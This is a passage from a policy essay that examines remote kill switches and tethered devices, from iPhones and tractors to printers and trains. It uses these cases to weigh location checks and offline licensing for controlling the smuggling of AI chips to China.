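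The figures for the first months come from CBS News' *Crime data show iPhone "kill switch" curbs thefts*. The New York figures compare January to May 2014 with the same months of 2013, and those for the other two cities compare the six months before and after Apple's launch. The later figures come from SC Media's *Smartphone thefts decline following introduction of “kill switch”* and Fortune (2015).

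Thefts of Samsung phones, which had no kill switch until April 2014, rose while iPhone thefts fell. This suggests that better policing or a general fall in crime does not explain the drop in iPhone thefts. New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, concluded that "criminals have learned to target devices without available kill switches", as WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reported. If Schneiderman was right, thieves shifted some of their thefts from iPhone owners to people whose phones had no kill switch.

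San Francisco's full-year counts suggest that this displacement was limited. SFBay reports 2,368 smartphone robberies in 2013 and 1,728 in 2014. iPhone robberies fell from 1,559 to 936, which accounts for nearly the whole decline. By subtraction, robberies of other phones went from 809 to 792.

These numbers call for caution because the officials who published them had campaigned for the laws, and the counts don't adjust for how many people carried each brand. 2013 was also an exceptionally bad year, so some of the decline may just have been a return from a peak. Nationally, thefts fell by 32% to 2.1 million in 2014, according to IT Business Edge, but that was still more than in 2012. According to the same article, Seattle and Austin did not fit the favourable pattern. San Francisco's phone robberies kept falling, to half their 2013 level by 2016, according to MacSurfer, but ABC7 News' *Smartphone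 theft down in San Francisco, but not on BART* (2017) found no such improvement on the region's trains. The kill switch probably did cause a substantial fall in iPhone theft in its first year or two, but it is unclear how much of the later decline it explains.

### What phone thieves did next

A locked iPhone still contains a screen, cameras and other parts that a thief can sell. Apple extended Activation Lock to some of these parts only in 2024.

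Thieves also found ways to get the password, so they didn't need to know how to break the lock itself. Some texted victims, posing as Apple, to say that the missing phone had been found, and included a link to a fake login page. Others watched people type their passcodes in bars and then took the phones. The passcode was enough to change the owner's Apple password and switch off Activation Lock. Apple introduced an optional protection against this in January 2024.

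Thieves also exported phones. Mobile networks can block phones reported stolen, but many countries don't share their lists, so a phone blocked in Britain may work elsewhere. In October 2025, London's police said they had broken up a gang suspected of sending up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. London had reported the largest early drop of the three cities, but it evidently did not last. Police recorded about 80,000 phone thefts there in 2024, almost three times as many as in 2020, although the pandemic had kept people at home that year.

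### Stolen harvesters and pirate television cards

In spring 2022, Russian troops took 27 farm machines worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, according to a CNN report that relied on an unnamed local businessman. Some of the machines ended up more than 700 miles away in Chechnya, where the thieves found that they would not start because somebody had locked them remotely.

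The lock kept the thieves from using the machines, at least for a while, but it did not deter the theft, presumably because the soldiers didn't know about it. CNN's source also said the thieves had found consultants in Russia who were trying to get around the lock, and that even the spare parts would earn them some money. A combine harvester like these costs about $300,000, roughly the price of eight H100 chips. At such prices it makes sense to hire a specialist to break the lock, which it seldom does for one stolen phone.

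DirecTV, an American satellite television company, fought piracy by disabling smart cards remotely. Its receivers needed these cards to decode channels, and pirates sold reprogrammed ones that decoded everything. Over several months, DirecTV sent the cards fragments of code in its ordinary broadcast. Each fragment looked harmless, and pirates had to accept them to keep their receivers working. On 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV activated the finished program, which looked for altered cards and wrote a fault into a part of their memory that nobody could rewrite. According to one account that circulated online, this destroyed 98% of pirate cards, though nobody could count them.

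Pirates recovered fairly soon. They sold small circuit boards that bypassed the fault in damaged cards, and many viewers moved to hacked versions of a newer DirecTV card. DirecTV suppressed most of the piracy only by replacing its customers' cards, which took until 2004. Disabling the pirate cards had given the company some time, but it needed better hardware to use that time.

### When a control deters

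What a thief gains from a disabled device depends on how much of its value survives. Let *V* be the price of a working device, *S* the price of its parts, and *R* the cost of getting it to work again. Once somebody has disabled the device, its value to the thief is

max(*S*, *V* − *R*)

Stealing a locked phone is worthwhile only if the thief can make more from it than the cost and risk of the theft. Suppose the phone sells for $400 unlocked and its parts sell for $100. If getting past the lock costs $350, the thief would make only $50 by reselling the phone, so selling the parts is better. If a phishing message gets the password for $20, the phone is worth $380 to the thief, and the lock has made almost no difference.

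Activation Lock worked best while street thieves had no cheap way to restore a phone. Phishing then lowered *R*, and foreign dealers who bought locked phones raised *S*. DirecTV made *R* very high overnight, and the pirates' circuit boards brought it down again. A control also deters only thieves who know about it beforehand, and the soldiers in Melitopol apparently did not.

A phone owner or tractor dealer who has been robbed knows about the theft and wants the stolen device disabled. A diverted AI chip often has no such victim, because the company that bought it may be part of the scheme and keep claiming that the chip is in Malaysia. A government that could switch off chips remotely would therefore need some way to learn which ones had been diverted. Expiring permits partly avoid this problem, but the authoriser still has to know when to refuse a renewal.

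Permits could in principle lower the resale value of smuggled chips, as Activation Lock did for stolen phones. A smuggled chip that fell to 1% of its performance would be worth little more than its parts. A dealer with a few dozen of them could not afford to break the lock, though a network with thousands might.

A location check does not stop a smuggled chip from working. Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal inside China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes, and prices there may be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges. Because the check does not reduce the chip's value, *V*, any deterrent must come from consequences for the people who diverted it.

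### How many chips are smuggled

The best-known estimate, from CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), is that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated two smuggling routes rather than counting chips. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and ship them on. In the other, front companies set up as real cloud providers, buy in bulk and re-export some of the chips. The researchers based inputs such as order size on press reports where they could. They also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, but warned that these data were "patchy and likely unreliable".

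Epoch AI has since estimated that the total smuggled by the end of 2025 was 660,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 660,000 H100s), with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The actual number of chips is lower, about 466,000, because many of them were newer and faster than the H100.

Epoch AI estimated the scale of diversion in two ways. Prosecutors and journalists have alleged the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted the doubtful cases and assumed that about a quarter of all diversion had been detected, which gave roughly 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The two estimates are close, which is somewhat reassuring. But nobody knows the true detection rate, and Epoch AI chose its value partly by looking at tax evasion and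 corporate fraud.

Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on that guess. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Individual shipments are much harder to find in public records. C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, together worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It said its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume".

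Jensen Huang admitted to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling was happening, but his admission did little to show how much of it there was. McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Huang thought he had probably become aware of the possibility around 2025, and complains that he could not or would not say how many chips were involved. Mollman reported that when Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged Huang's earlier statements, he replied that they were not lies, because he had believed that one suspected customer, Megaspeed, was not diverting chips.

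### What CSET found about location checks

CSET published the most thorough assessment so far of location checks for enforcing export controls. Its researchers compared five approaches: inspector visits, chips mailed in by their owners, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and timed pings. They judged each approach by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

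Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. GPS signals, for example, are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer. The worry with video is that the owner controls the camera.

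To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The result therefore can't depend much on the exact numbers assumed, though it could still be wrong if every scenario left out the same problem. CSET describes the cost of pings as "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than IAPS's earlier suggestion that a software scheme could cost less than $1 million. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate, that the scheme would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, had a budget of $191 million in 2025, so even the higher figure would be under 7% of it.

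CSET concluded that location checks would generate leads by flagging chips that were not where they should be, and would make smugglers spend money on evading them. Feldgoise said that the added cost could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable".

We may be unable to tell whether location checks deter chip smuggling, even after the checks begin. Police could see iPhone robberies fall because victims had reported them both before and after Apple's change. Nobody has such a baseline for chips. Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 were smuggled in 2025, with a range of 110,000 to 751,000. If location checks cut smuggling by a third from that estimate, to about 187,000 chips, the new figure would still be well inside the old range. Counting alarms wouldn't settle the question either, since a fall in alarms could mean that smugglers had given up or that they had learned to fool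 the checks.

### From a lead to a penalty

A smuggler faces no penalty for a missing chip until somebody acts on the alarm. An investigator has to find out who bought the chip and who resold it, visit the place where it should be, and gather enough evidence for a prosecution, a fine or at least a halt to further sales. American authorities already use location data in this way. They have hidden trackers in chip shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A hidden tracker can help catch a smuggler but deters only those who suspect it is there, so a compulsory check that everyone knows about is more likely to deter smuggling.

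The Megaspeed case shows what regular checks might add. The Singapore company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of them. Mollman reported that Huang told senators there was an impression that Megaspeed's people "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

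Regular pings would have prompted questions about Megaspeed's chips much sooner. Megaspeed bought about 4,000 chips a month on average. If a front company of that size diverted everything it bought, about 96,000 chips would be gone by the time of an audit after two years. A monthly check could reveal a problem after 4,000 to 8,000 chips. The seller could then stop deliveries, which would limit the size of the scheme even if nobody went to prison.

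But pings would not have answered the question, because a chip boxed in a warehouse has no power and cannot reply. A controller could not tell it apart from a chip in China that its new owner had disconnected. An honest company waiting for its data centre to be finished would therefore look just as suspicious, and somebody would still have had to open the boxes.

Stopping deliveries is also hard. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list in June 2025, but McGuire writes that Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other Nvidia customers. A smuggler can also start again under another name. According to Transformer, the shell companies involved often disappear once the chips have been shipped. At a profit of $20,000 per chip, diverting 4,000 chips in a month would bring in $80 million, which would pay for many new companies. Monthly checks would force smugglers to replace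 their front companies more often and give investigators new leads each time, but on their own they might not make the business unprofitable.

So the deterrent depends heavily on BIS, which is small. CNAS estimated that smugglers' profits from three reported cases were more than double the bureau's annual budget for export enforcement. More leads would help BIS choose where to send its inspectors, but if it lacked the time to pursue them, smugglers would soon notice. CNAS recommended a larger budget and rewards for whistleblowers alongside location checks. Whistleblowers could identify a shell company's real owners, which chips cannot do.

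### Renting chips that stay abroad

Location checks also miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and use over the internet, since those chips are where their owners say they are. Megaspeed rented chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. On 11 November 2026, Grunewald described this as generally legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was based in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude the rented chips.

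If location checks made smuggling more expensive, some buyers would presumably rent chips instead, much as phone thieves turned to Samsung phones when iPhones became harder to sell. Rentals could also shift between countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warned that restricting rentals only in foreign data centres would encourage Chinese firms to rent from data centres in the United States.

The US government closed much of this gap on 16 November 2026, five days after Grunewald's article. New rules prohibit Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips they are not allowed to buy, according to McGuire, and require a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Much of what Megaspeed did openly would now be illegal, but a location check would be no better at detecting it. To enforce the rental ban, officials need to know who a cloud company's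 customers are and who controls them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* had already argued for a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like banks' identity checks, because without one the government cannot tell how China is using the chips it accesses remotely.

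## How tethers fail owners who have done nothing wrong

Most owners of tethered devices never break a rule, but their devices rely on the same servers, keys and updates as everyone else's. A device can stop working because the controller ends a service, a server goes down, a security certificate expires or an update is faulty. The controller doesn't intend to hurt the owner in any of these cases, unlike a maker that changes the terms of a sale to earn more from it.

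### Services that end

After Nest announced the end of the Revolv hub, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigated whether the company had broken consumer-protection law. The hub shut down on 19 June 2016, five weeks later than Nest had announced, according to the FTC's letter closing the case (FTC, 2016). *FTC's Revolv investigation* notes that the hub had come with a "lifetime subscription", and FTC staff were concerned that reasonable buyers would not have expected it to become unusable. They took no action, partly because Nest was giving full refunds and had sold only a "limited number" of hubs (the letter gives no figure).

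Spotify's Car Thing, a $90 music controller for cars, had an even shorter life. Consumer Reports' *How to Kill a Smart Device* says Spotify sold it for only five months from February 2022 and took a $31 million write-down. Spotify shut down every unit in December 2024, according to MacRumors' *Spotify's Car Thing Accessory is Officially Dead* (2024), so even customers who bought one at launch had less than three years' use. Consumer Reports says this keeps happening because the buyer pays once, while the company has to pay for servers and engineers every month for as long as the device works.

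Belkin closed the cloud service for its Wemo home devices on 31 January 2026. *Wemo Support Ending* lists 27 affected models, including plugs, heaters and a slow cooker, but doesn't give the number sold. Eight could keep working through Apple's HomeKit, which doesn't need Belkin's servers, but only if the owner had set this up before the deadline. Belkin offered refunds for products still under warranty. Based on the last sale dates it lists, only two models could still have been covered, both among the eight that work with HomeKit.

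Owners can also lose a device by resetting it after the service ends. The British supermarket Tesco turned off a server that its older tablets needed to restore factory settings. According to the GNU Project, any owner who then tried a factory reset was left with a useless tablet.

### Outages and expired certificates

In November 2021 an outage of Tesla's phone app left some drivers unable to unlock or start their cars. One of them was an hour from home, according to the BBC's *Tesla drivers left unable to start their cars after outage*. The website DownDetector received about 500 reports around the time the trouble began, and five hours later just over 60. These are complaints to a single website, so the number of stranded drivers is unknown. Tesla's cars also open with a key card or fob, but that didn't help drivers who had got used to the app and left the card at home.

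The Chromecast failure of March 2025 lasted much longer. A Chromecast is a small Google device that plays internet video on a television. Google's servers check that each one is genuine using a chain of certificates, which are signed files used to verify the keys in the devices. Cluley (2025), in *Chromecast chaos*, reports that one certificate in the chain was valid for ten years and appears to have expired on 9 March because nobody had renewed it. The second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio then began showing a message that they were untrusted, although nothing in the devices had changed.

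Google started sending out a fix on 13 March, but only connected devices could receive it (Google 2025). People who had tried a factory reset, a natural thing to do with a broken gadget, could not set their devices up again until they got a new version of Google's phone app, which reached everyone on 20 March. Google's updates give neither the cause nor the number of devices affected.

This failure matters for AI chips because the check closely resembled remote attestation. An expired certificate makes every device that depends on it fail on the same day, whereas ordinary faults appear in one device at a time.

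### One faulty update

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, can remotely update its software on customers' computers, which gives it a controller's power over machines it neither made nor sold. On 19 July 2024 it released a routine update to gather data on new methods of attack (CrowdStrike, *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)*, 2024). A fault in the update made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes (based on times in Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*). By then it had hit 8.5 million computers, under 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, 2024, citing Microsoft's figures).

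Many customers recovered within hours, but according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), it took until the evening of 29 July to get about 99% of the Windows machines back online. That recovery took roughly 200 times as long as the faulty update had been available.

CrowdStrike had relied on an automated validator to approve updates of this kind, without first testing them on real machines, according to The Stack. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the affected computers and waited for the results, only about 85,000 would have crashed.

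Its customers are mainly companies and public bodies with technical staff, so the incident is a better guide to data centres than a dead home hub is. For scale, the number of computers that crashed equals about 42% of Epoch AI's worldwide count of frontier AI chips.

### What buyers can find out beforehand

Few makers of connected products tell buyers how long the software support will last. The FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024) examined the makers' web pages for 184 products in 64 categories, from hearing aids to robot lawn mowers. The pages for 163 products (88.6%) gave neither a length of support nor an end date. Google searches did not turn up this information for 124 products (67.4%), and neither method found it for 120 (65%).

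Staff allowed three minutes for each search and did not open linked manuals or warranties, so a more patient buyer might have found more. They drew the sample largely from reviewers' lists of tested and recommended products, so it wasn't random. The information they did find was sometimes wrong. Two product pages suggested "lifetime" support, but the makers' support pages showed that software support for one would end in 2028 and security updates for the other had stopped in 2021.

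A company spending billions on AI chips would have lawyers to ask such questions. Under a licensing scheme, they would need to know how long somebody would keep issuing permits and what would happen to the chips afterwards.

### An outage under offline licensing

Offline licensing would expose AI chips to outages because a chip stops if it cannot renew its permit in time. Suppose that each permit lasts *L* days, that chips renew only when their permits expire, and that expiry dates fall evenly across the calendar. If the authoriser's server is down for *D* days, the share of chips that stop is

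*D* / *L*

for any outage no longer than *L*. A three-day outage under 30-day permits would therefore stop 10% of the fleet. The first chips stop almost at once and the last just before the server comes back, so the average loss across the whole fleet is *D*² / 2*L* days per chip, or 3.6 hours in this case.

The outage could disrupt a large training run more than that average suggests, because the run's chips usually work in step. In a cluster of 30,000 chips, about 1,000 permits would expire on each day of the outage, or one every 86 seconds, and each expiry could interrupt the run until the operator removed the chip. An operator might prefer to renew the whole cluster on one day. The same outage would then have a 10% chance of stopping the whole cluster and would otherwise stop nothing.

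Early renewal gives much better protection. Suppose every chip renews at half-life, when 15 days remain, and the new permit brings it back up to 30. Since every chip then has at least 15 days left when an outage begins, none stops until the outage passes fifteen days. If chips renew with *r* days left, the share that stops in an outage of between *r* and *L* days is

(*D* − *r*) / (*L* − *r*)

The slack that protects honest owners from outages also delays the authoriser in stopping dishonest ones. A chip receives no new permit whether the server is broken or the authoriser has refused one, so it keeps running for the same number of days in either case.

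| Permit and renewal rule | Renewals per chip each year | Chips stopped by a 3-day outage | Chips stopped by an 18-day outage | Time for a refusal to stop the first, average and last chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, renewed at expiry | 12 | 10% | 60% | 0, 15 and 30 days |
| 30 days, renewed with 15 left | 24 | None | 20% | 15, 22.5 and 30 days |
| 20 days, renewed with 10 left | 37 | None | 80% | 10, 15 and 20 days |
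| 7 days, renewed daily | 365 | None | All | 6, 6.5 and 7 days |

More frequent renewals somewhat improve the trade-off between stopping chips quickly and keeping them running through an outage. With 20-day permits renewed at half-life, the average chip stops 15 days after a refusal, as it would with 30-day permits renewed at expiry, but the fleet can survive a ten-day outage. This requires three times as many renewals. Under any schedule, a fleet that can survive an outage of a given length intact can also run for at least that long after the authoriser refuses to renew its permits.

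A fifteen-day delay probably matters little if the aim is to make smuggled chips hard to resell, but more if the aim is to halt a dangerous training run. At 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per chip per day, 30,000 H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in that time, which exceeds the European Union's threshold for extra obligations on a model's developer.

A direct command could stop chips faster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that includes offline licensing, and suggests that hardware could also shut down large clusters, remotely or automatically, once they exceeded a threshold. Such shutdowns would recreate the CrowdStrike problem, because one mistaken command or badly programmed meter could stop lawful clusters within minutes. Honest owners would bear most of that risk,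 since a smuggler can disconnect chips from the network that carries the command. The paper also proposes letting regulators revise thresholds quickly as algorithms improve, so an operator who missed a revision could cross the limit without knowing it.

Slack would be less reliable with Petrie's embedded off-switch, because a power cut erases each chip's allowance. If a storm also cut the link to the authoriser, every chip would stay idle until new licences arrived, even if the owner had renewed the day before. The owner would be in much the same position as the people who had reset their Chromecasts.

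### If the authoriser fails or loses its key

Jawbone's fitness trackers all stopped working when the company shut down in 2017, according to the GNU Project. Nvidia is unlikely to shut down soon, but smaller chipmakers might. If a bankrupt maker had also been the authoriser, its customers' chips would stop when their permits expired, unless somebody took over the private key and the records. Humphries argues that ending support for a device and blocking replacement software are separate choices, but ending support for a licensed chip would have the same effect as blocking replacement software unless the maker first handed over its key or unlocked the chips. A government authoriser would survive the maker's bankruptcy, although a budget dispute could still interrupt its work.

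Losing the key itself would be worse, because there would be nothing to hand over. In Petrie's main design, the matching public key is built permanently into the circuits, so the authoriser could not switch existing chips to a new key, and they would all stop for good once their allowances ran out.

If the key were stolen, the same permanence would prevent the authoriser from cancelling it, and the thief could go on licensing chips. Replaceable keys would let the authoriser cancel a stolen one, but every honest owner would then have to install the new key and obtain new permits before the old ones lapsed, and some would presumably miss the deadline.

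Backup copies of a key make loss less likely but theft more likely. Suppose each storage site has a 1% chance of a fire that destroys its contents and a 1% chance of a burglary, and that all these risks are independent. Keeping complete copies at three sites instead of one cuts the risk of losing every copy from 1% to one in a million, but raises the risk that a thief gets one from 1% to almost 3%. Cryptographers can instead divide a key into three parts so that any two are enough to sign. With one part at each site, the risks of loss and theft are both about 0.03%.

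### Lawful owners who look suspicious

Some data centres are air-gapped (not connected to outside networks) because they handle classified work, medical records or trade secrets. Their chips cannot respond to location pings, and a rule requiring them to contact a server would make them unusable. Couriers could bring in permits, but under Petrie's design, the random numbers from the security blocks would also have to leave the site. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, these numbers would fill 1.6 gigabytes. They would fit easily on a memory stick, but the size of the file would reveal roughly how many chips the site had, which a defence ministry might want to keep secret.

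A simpler permit that names a chip and an expiry date would need no outgoing data once the authoriser had a list of the chips, but somebody would still have to hold that list. An inspector with the right security clearance could check the chips' location instead of relying on pings.

Resale can also harm innocent buyers. The seller of a used chip might forget to tell the authoriser about the sale, or might have unknowingly bought the chip from a smuggler. The new owner would discover the problem when a renewal failed, much as the buyer of a used iPhone may discover that the previous owner left Activation Lock on. The authoriser could renew permits for anyone who had bought in good faith, but smugglers would then have an incentive to sell through people who didn't know the chips were smuggled.

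Sanctions can also hit the wrong company when two firms have similar names or an ownership record is out of date. The American ban on renting large quantities of chips to Chinese companies makes ownership records more important. If officials wrongly decided that a cloud company was a front and refused its renewals, all its customers would lose their computing power too. If permits were renewed halfway through their term, the company would have at least fifteen days to appeal before the first chip stopped, but an overstretched agency might easily take longer to correct the mistake.

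### Fail-open and fail-closed

A designer has to decide in advance who loses out when a device cannot reach its controller. A fail-open device keeps working, so the controller loses out. Consumer Reports gives the example of Ecobee, which stopped supporting its first internet-connected thermostat in 2024, eleven years after it stopped selling the model. The thermostat would get no more updates, but it would still control heating and cooling.

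A fail-open licence would not hinder a smuggler, who could disconnect the chip and use it indefinitely. A licence therefore has to fail closed eventually, and the designer can only choose how soon that happens and how severely it restricts the chip. When Microsoft Office missed its 31-day check, users could still read and print their documents. An equally mild restriction is hard to find for a chip. A hospital that relied on one would find a drop to 1% of normal performance, as in RAND's scheme, almost as bad as a complete stop.

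A location check that only reports where chips are can fail open without losing its purpose. If its server breaks down, the chips keep computing, though the controller temporarily can't locate them. An expired certificate could make every chip of one model look suspicious at once, as it did with the Chromecasts, but the chips would still work. The controller could also guess the cause, since smugglers are unlikely to have taken every chip of that model at the same time.

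False alarms would still be a nuisance under a report-only scheme. If a check wrongly flagged one lawful chip in 1,000 each month, it would raise about 100 false alarms a month among the 100,000 chips that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers, and about 20,000 if the check covered all the frontier chips in Epoch AI's count. Investigators could settle many of these with a phone call, but a cautious seller might hold back deliveries in the meantime. If each alarm automatically blocked a permit renewal, the same errors could stop 20,000 lawful chips a month, and the scheme would no longer be report-only in practice.

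Monitoring software can also crash the machine it runs on. CrowdStrike's faulty update was meant to gather data, but the software ran so deep inside Windows that the error crashed the whole computer. A location check in a chip's firmware could do similar damage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund describes the check as running separately from the owner's work, which would require designers to keep it apart from the code the chip needs to compute. Operators would also need to be able to test each update on a few chips first. CrowdStrike promised its customers more control of this kind after the crash, according to The Stack.

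## How controllers have used their power beyond its stated purpose

On 13 September 2016, HP printers in many countries began rejecting ink cartridges made by other companies. HP had put the restriction into a firmware update months earlier and set it to start on that date. Owners had accepted the update as ordinary maintenance, but HP used it to protect its ink sales. This is scope expansion, in which a controller uses a control for purposes beyond those it stated when introducing it.

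### Charging owners again

The Dutch cartridge seller 123inkt received more than 1,000 complaints in one day and worked out that HP had set in advance the date its printers would start rejecting some other companies' cartridges. HP said it was protecting its intellectual property. Two weeks later it apologised for explaining the change badly and offered an optional update that removed the restriction. In 2018 HP agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle an American class action and promised not to restore the restriction on the affected models. It kept similar restrictions on other printers, and in 2020 Italy's competition authority fined it €10 million for not telling buyers about them clearly.

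Futurehome, a Norwegian maker of smart-home hubs, went bankrupt in 2025. According to Fight to Repair's *Gotcha! How Smart Device Makers Are Using Software Updates To Seize Control*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns for repair rights, the new owners told about 30,000 customers to pay $117 a year. A firmware update disabled the hub's local functions for anyone who refused. The repair campaigner Louis Rossmann complained that Futurehome had buried the news deep in its website, and he offered $5,000 to anyone who could restore the hubs. The disabled functions ran inside the home, so the cost of running servers doesn't explain why Futurehome disabled them. The case also shows that a tether passes to whoever buys the company, and the new owner may use it differently.

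Other makers have collected smaller sums. Peloton began charging $95 to activate a second-hand exercise bike or treadmill, as Fight to Repair also reported. Samsung used a software update to put advertisements on the screens of refrigerators it had already sold, according to Humphries.

BMW's heated seats are a weaker example than the cases they are often listed with. From 2022, BMW offered subscriptions in some countries to switch on seat heaters already installed in the car. Owners resented paying for equipment they had already bought, and BMW dropped the scheme the following year. Buyers could know about the charge beforehand and lost nothing they had been using, so BMW had not changed the purpose of a control after the sale.

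### Keeping repair work

Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere tractors, has the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its machines. It finds faults and matches new parts to the machine. The US Federal Trade Commission and five states sued Deere in January 2025, after years of complaints from farmers. They alleged that Deere had gained an illegal monopoly over repairs by giving the full version of the software only to its authorised dealers, and that this made farmers wait longer and pay more. Deere called the suit baseless and said it could not monopolise repair services because it did not provide them directly (Raza, 2026, *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment*).

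The two sides settled on 8 July 2026. According to the FTC, Deere must offer farmers and independent workshops the same repair tools as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms, for ten years. It doesn't have to share a new tool until more than half of its American dealers can use it, so it could still keep a tool exclusive by giving it to no more than half of them. Deere will pay the states $1 million for their costs. Farmers get money from a separate $99 million class-action settlement reached in April, which has drawn its own opposition.

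According to the text published by the Minnesota Attorney General, the FTC settlement gains the force of law when a judge signs it, though Deere has promised to comply in the meantime. *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* (Lipton, 2026) reported in August that campaigners welcomed the terms but questioned why the government had not gone to trial. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had voted against filing the suit because he thought it would disrupt settlement talks that might have helped farmers sooner. Without a trial, no court has decided whether Deere broke the law in this case.

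The allegations against the Polish train maker Newag are more serious, and Newag denies them. Its Impuls trains kept breaking down, often after independent workshops had serviced them. One workshop, SPS, hired members of a hacking group called Dragon Sector to find out why. They analysed the software in the trains' control computers and concluded that somebody had deliberately programmed it to stop the trains under certain conditions. Woźniak, in *Newag admits*, describes some of them:

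- One train refused to run from 21 November to 1 December and again from 21 December to 1 January. An independent workshop had planned to service it in November 2021.
- Other trains locked when their GPS position fell inside areas that contained independent workshops. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* reports that this happened after ten days there.
- Standing still for more than 21 days could also trigger a lock.

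Poland's computer emergency response team found the analysis credible. The hackers unlocked many of the trains by changing stored settings. They did not modify the software, because a modified version would have needed new safety certification, so they could not unlock the train that had the date lock.

Newag suggested that competitors had tampered with its software. In 2024 it sued SPS and the hackers for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). It is seeking almost 6 million złotys (about €1.4 million). At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, the judge refused its request for a closed trial. As Woźniak points out, Newag states in its own claim that the hackers installed no modified software, so it is hard to see how they could have planted the locks. Newag (2025) still blamed "anomalies" on unauthorised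 interference and warned that the hackers were teaching others how to attack trains. Polish antitrust and criminal investigators have also looked into the case (Rollingstock Agency, *Newaggate*).

If the experts are right, somebody set up a train so that a location signal would disable it without anyone sending a command. The buyers were railway companies with their own engineers, but they still needed outside specialists to find the cause.

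### Taking back what customers had bought

Amazon promoted the wireless link in its Kindle e-reader as a way to deliver books within a minute. In July 2009 it used the link to delete copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm*, because the publisher that had uploaded them did not hold the American rights. Amazon refunded the price, and customers found out when the books disappeared. Jeff Bezos, then the company's chief executive, called the deletion "stupid". A student whose notes on *1984* had become useless sued, and Amazon settled for $150,000.

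In the settlement, Amazon promised not to delete purchased books from American customers' Kindles, with a few exceptions, including when a court or regulator ordered it to. Amazon thus gave up much of its discretion but kept the ability to delete books, and a government could still order it to do so.

Sony advertised that the PlayStation 3 could run Linux, then removed the feature in a 2010 update, citing security. Owners who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network and could not play some new games. Many had bought the console only for games and lost little by updating. The US Air Force, however, was building a supercomputer from about 1,700 of the consoles. It could keep running Linux on them by not installing the update, but replacements and consoles repaired by Sony might lack the feature. An American class action ended in 2018 with a fund of $3.75 million for everyone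 affected.

### Pressing borrowers to pay

Some American lenders will finance a car for a buyer with poor credit only if the car has a starter-interrupt device. When a payment is late, the lender sends a signal and the car won't start. Lenders present the device as a substitute for sending someone to repossess the car. Michael Corkery and Jessica Silver-Greenberg reported in the New York Times in 2014 that about two million cars had the device.

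According to the same report, Mary Bolender of Las Vegas could not drive her feverish ten-year-old daughter to hospital because her lender had disabled the car when she was three days behind on her payments. Another woman said her car had shut down while she was driving on a motorway. Makers reply that the devices can only stop a car from starting. Many of the devices also transmit the car's location, and one lender used this to find and repossess the car of a woman who had fled from an abusive husband to a shelter. These accounts came from borrowers and their lawyers, and they don't show how often such things happen.

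People other than the lender can also misuse the power to disable cars remotely. In 2010 a former employee of a car dealership in Austin, Texas, used a colleague's password to disable more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. An authoriser of AI chips would face the same risk from its own staff.

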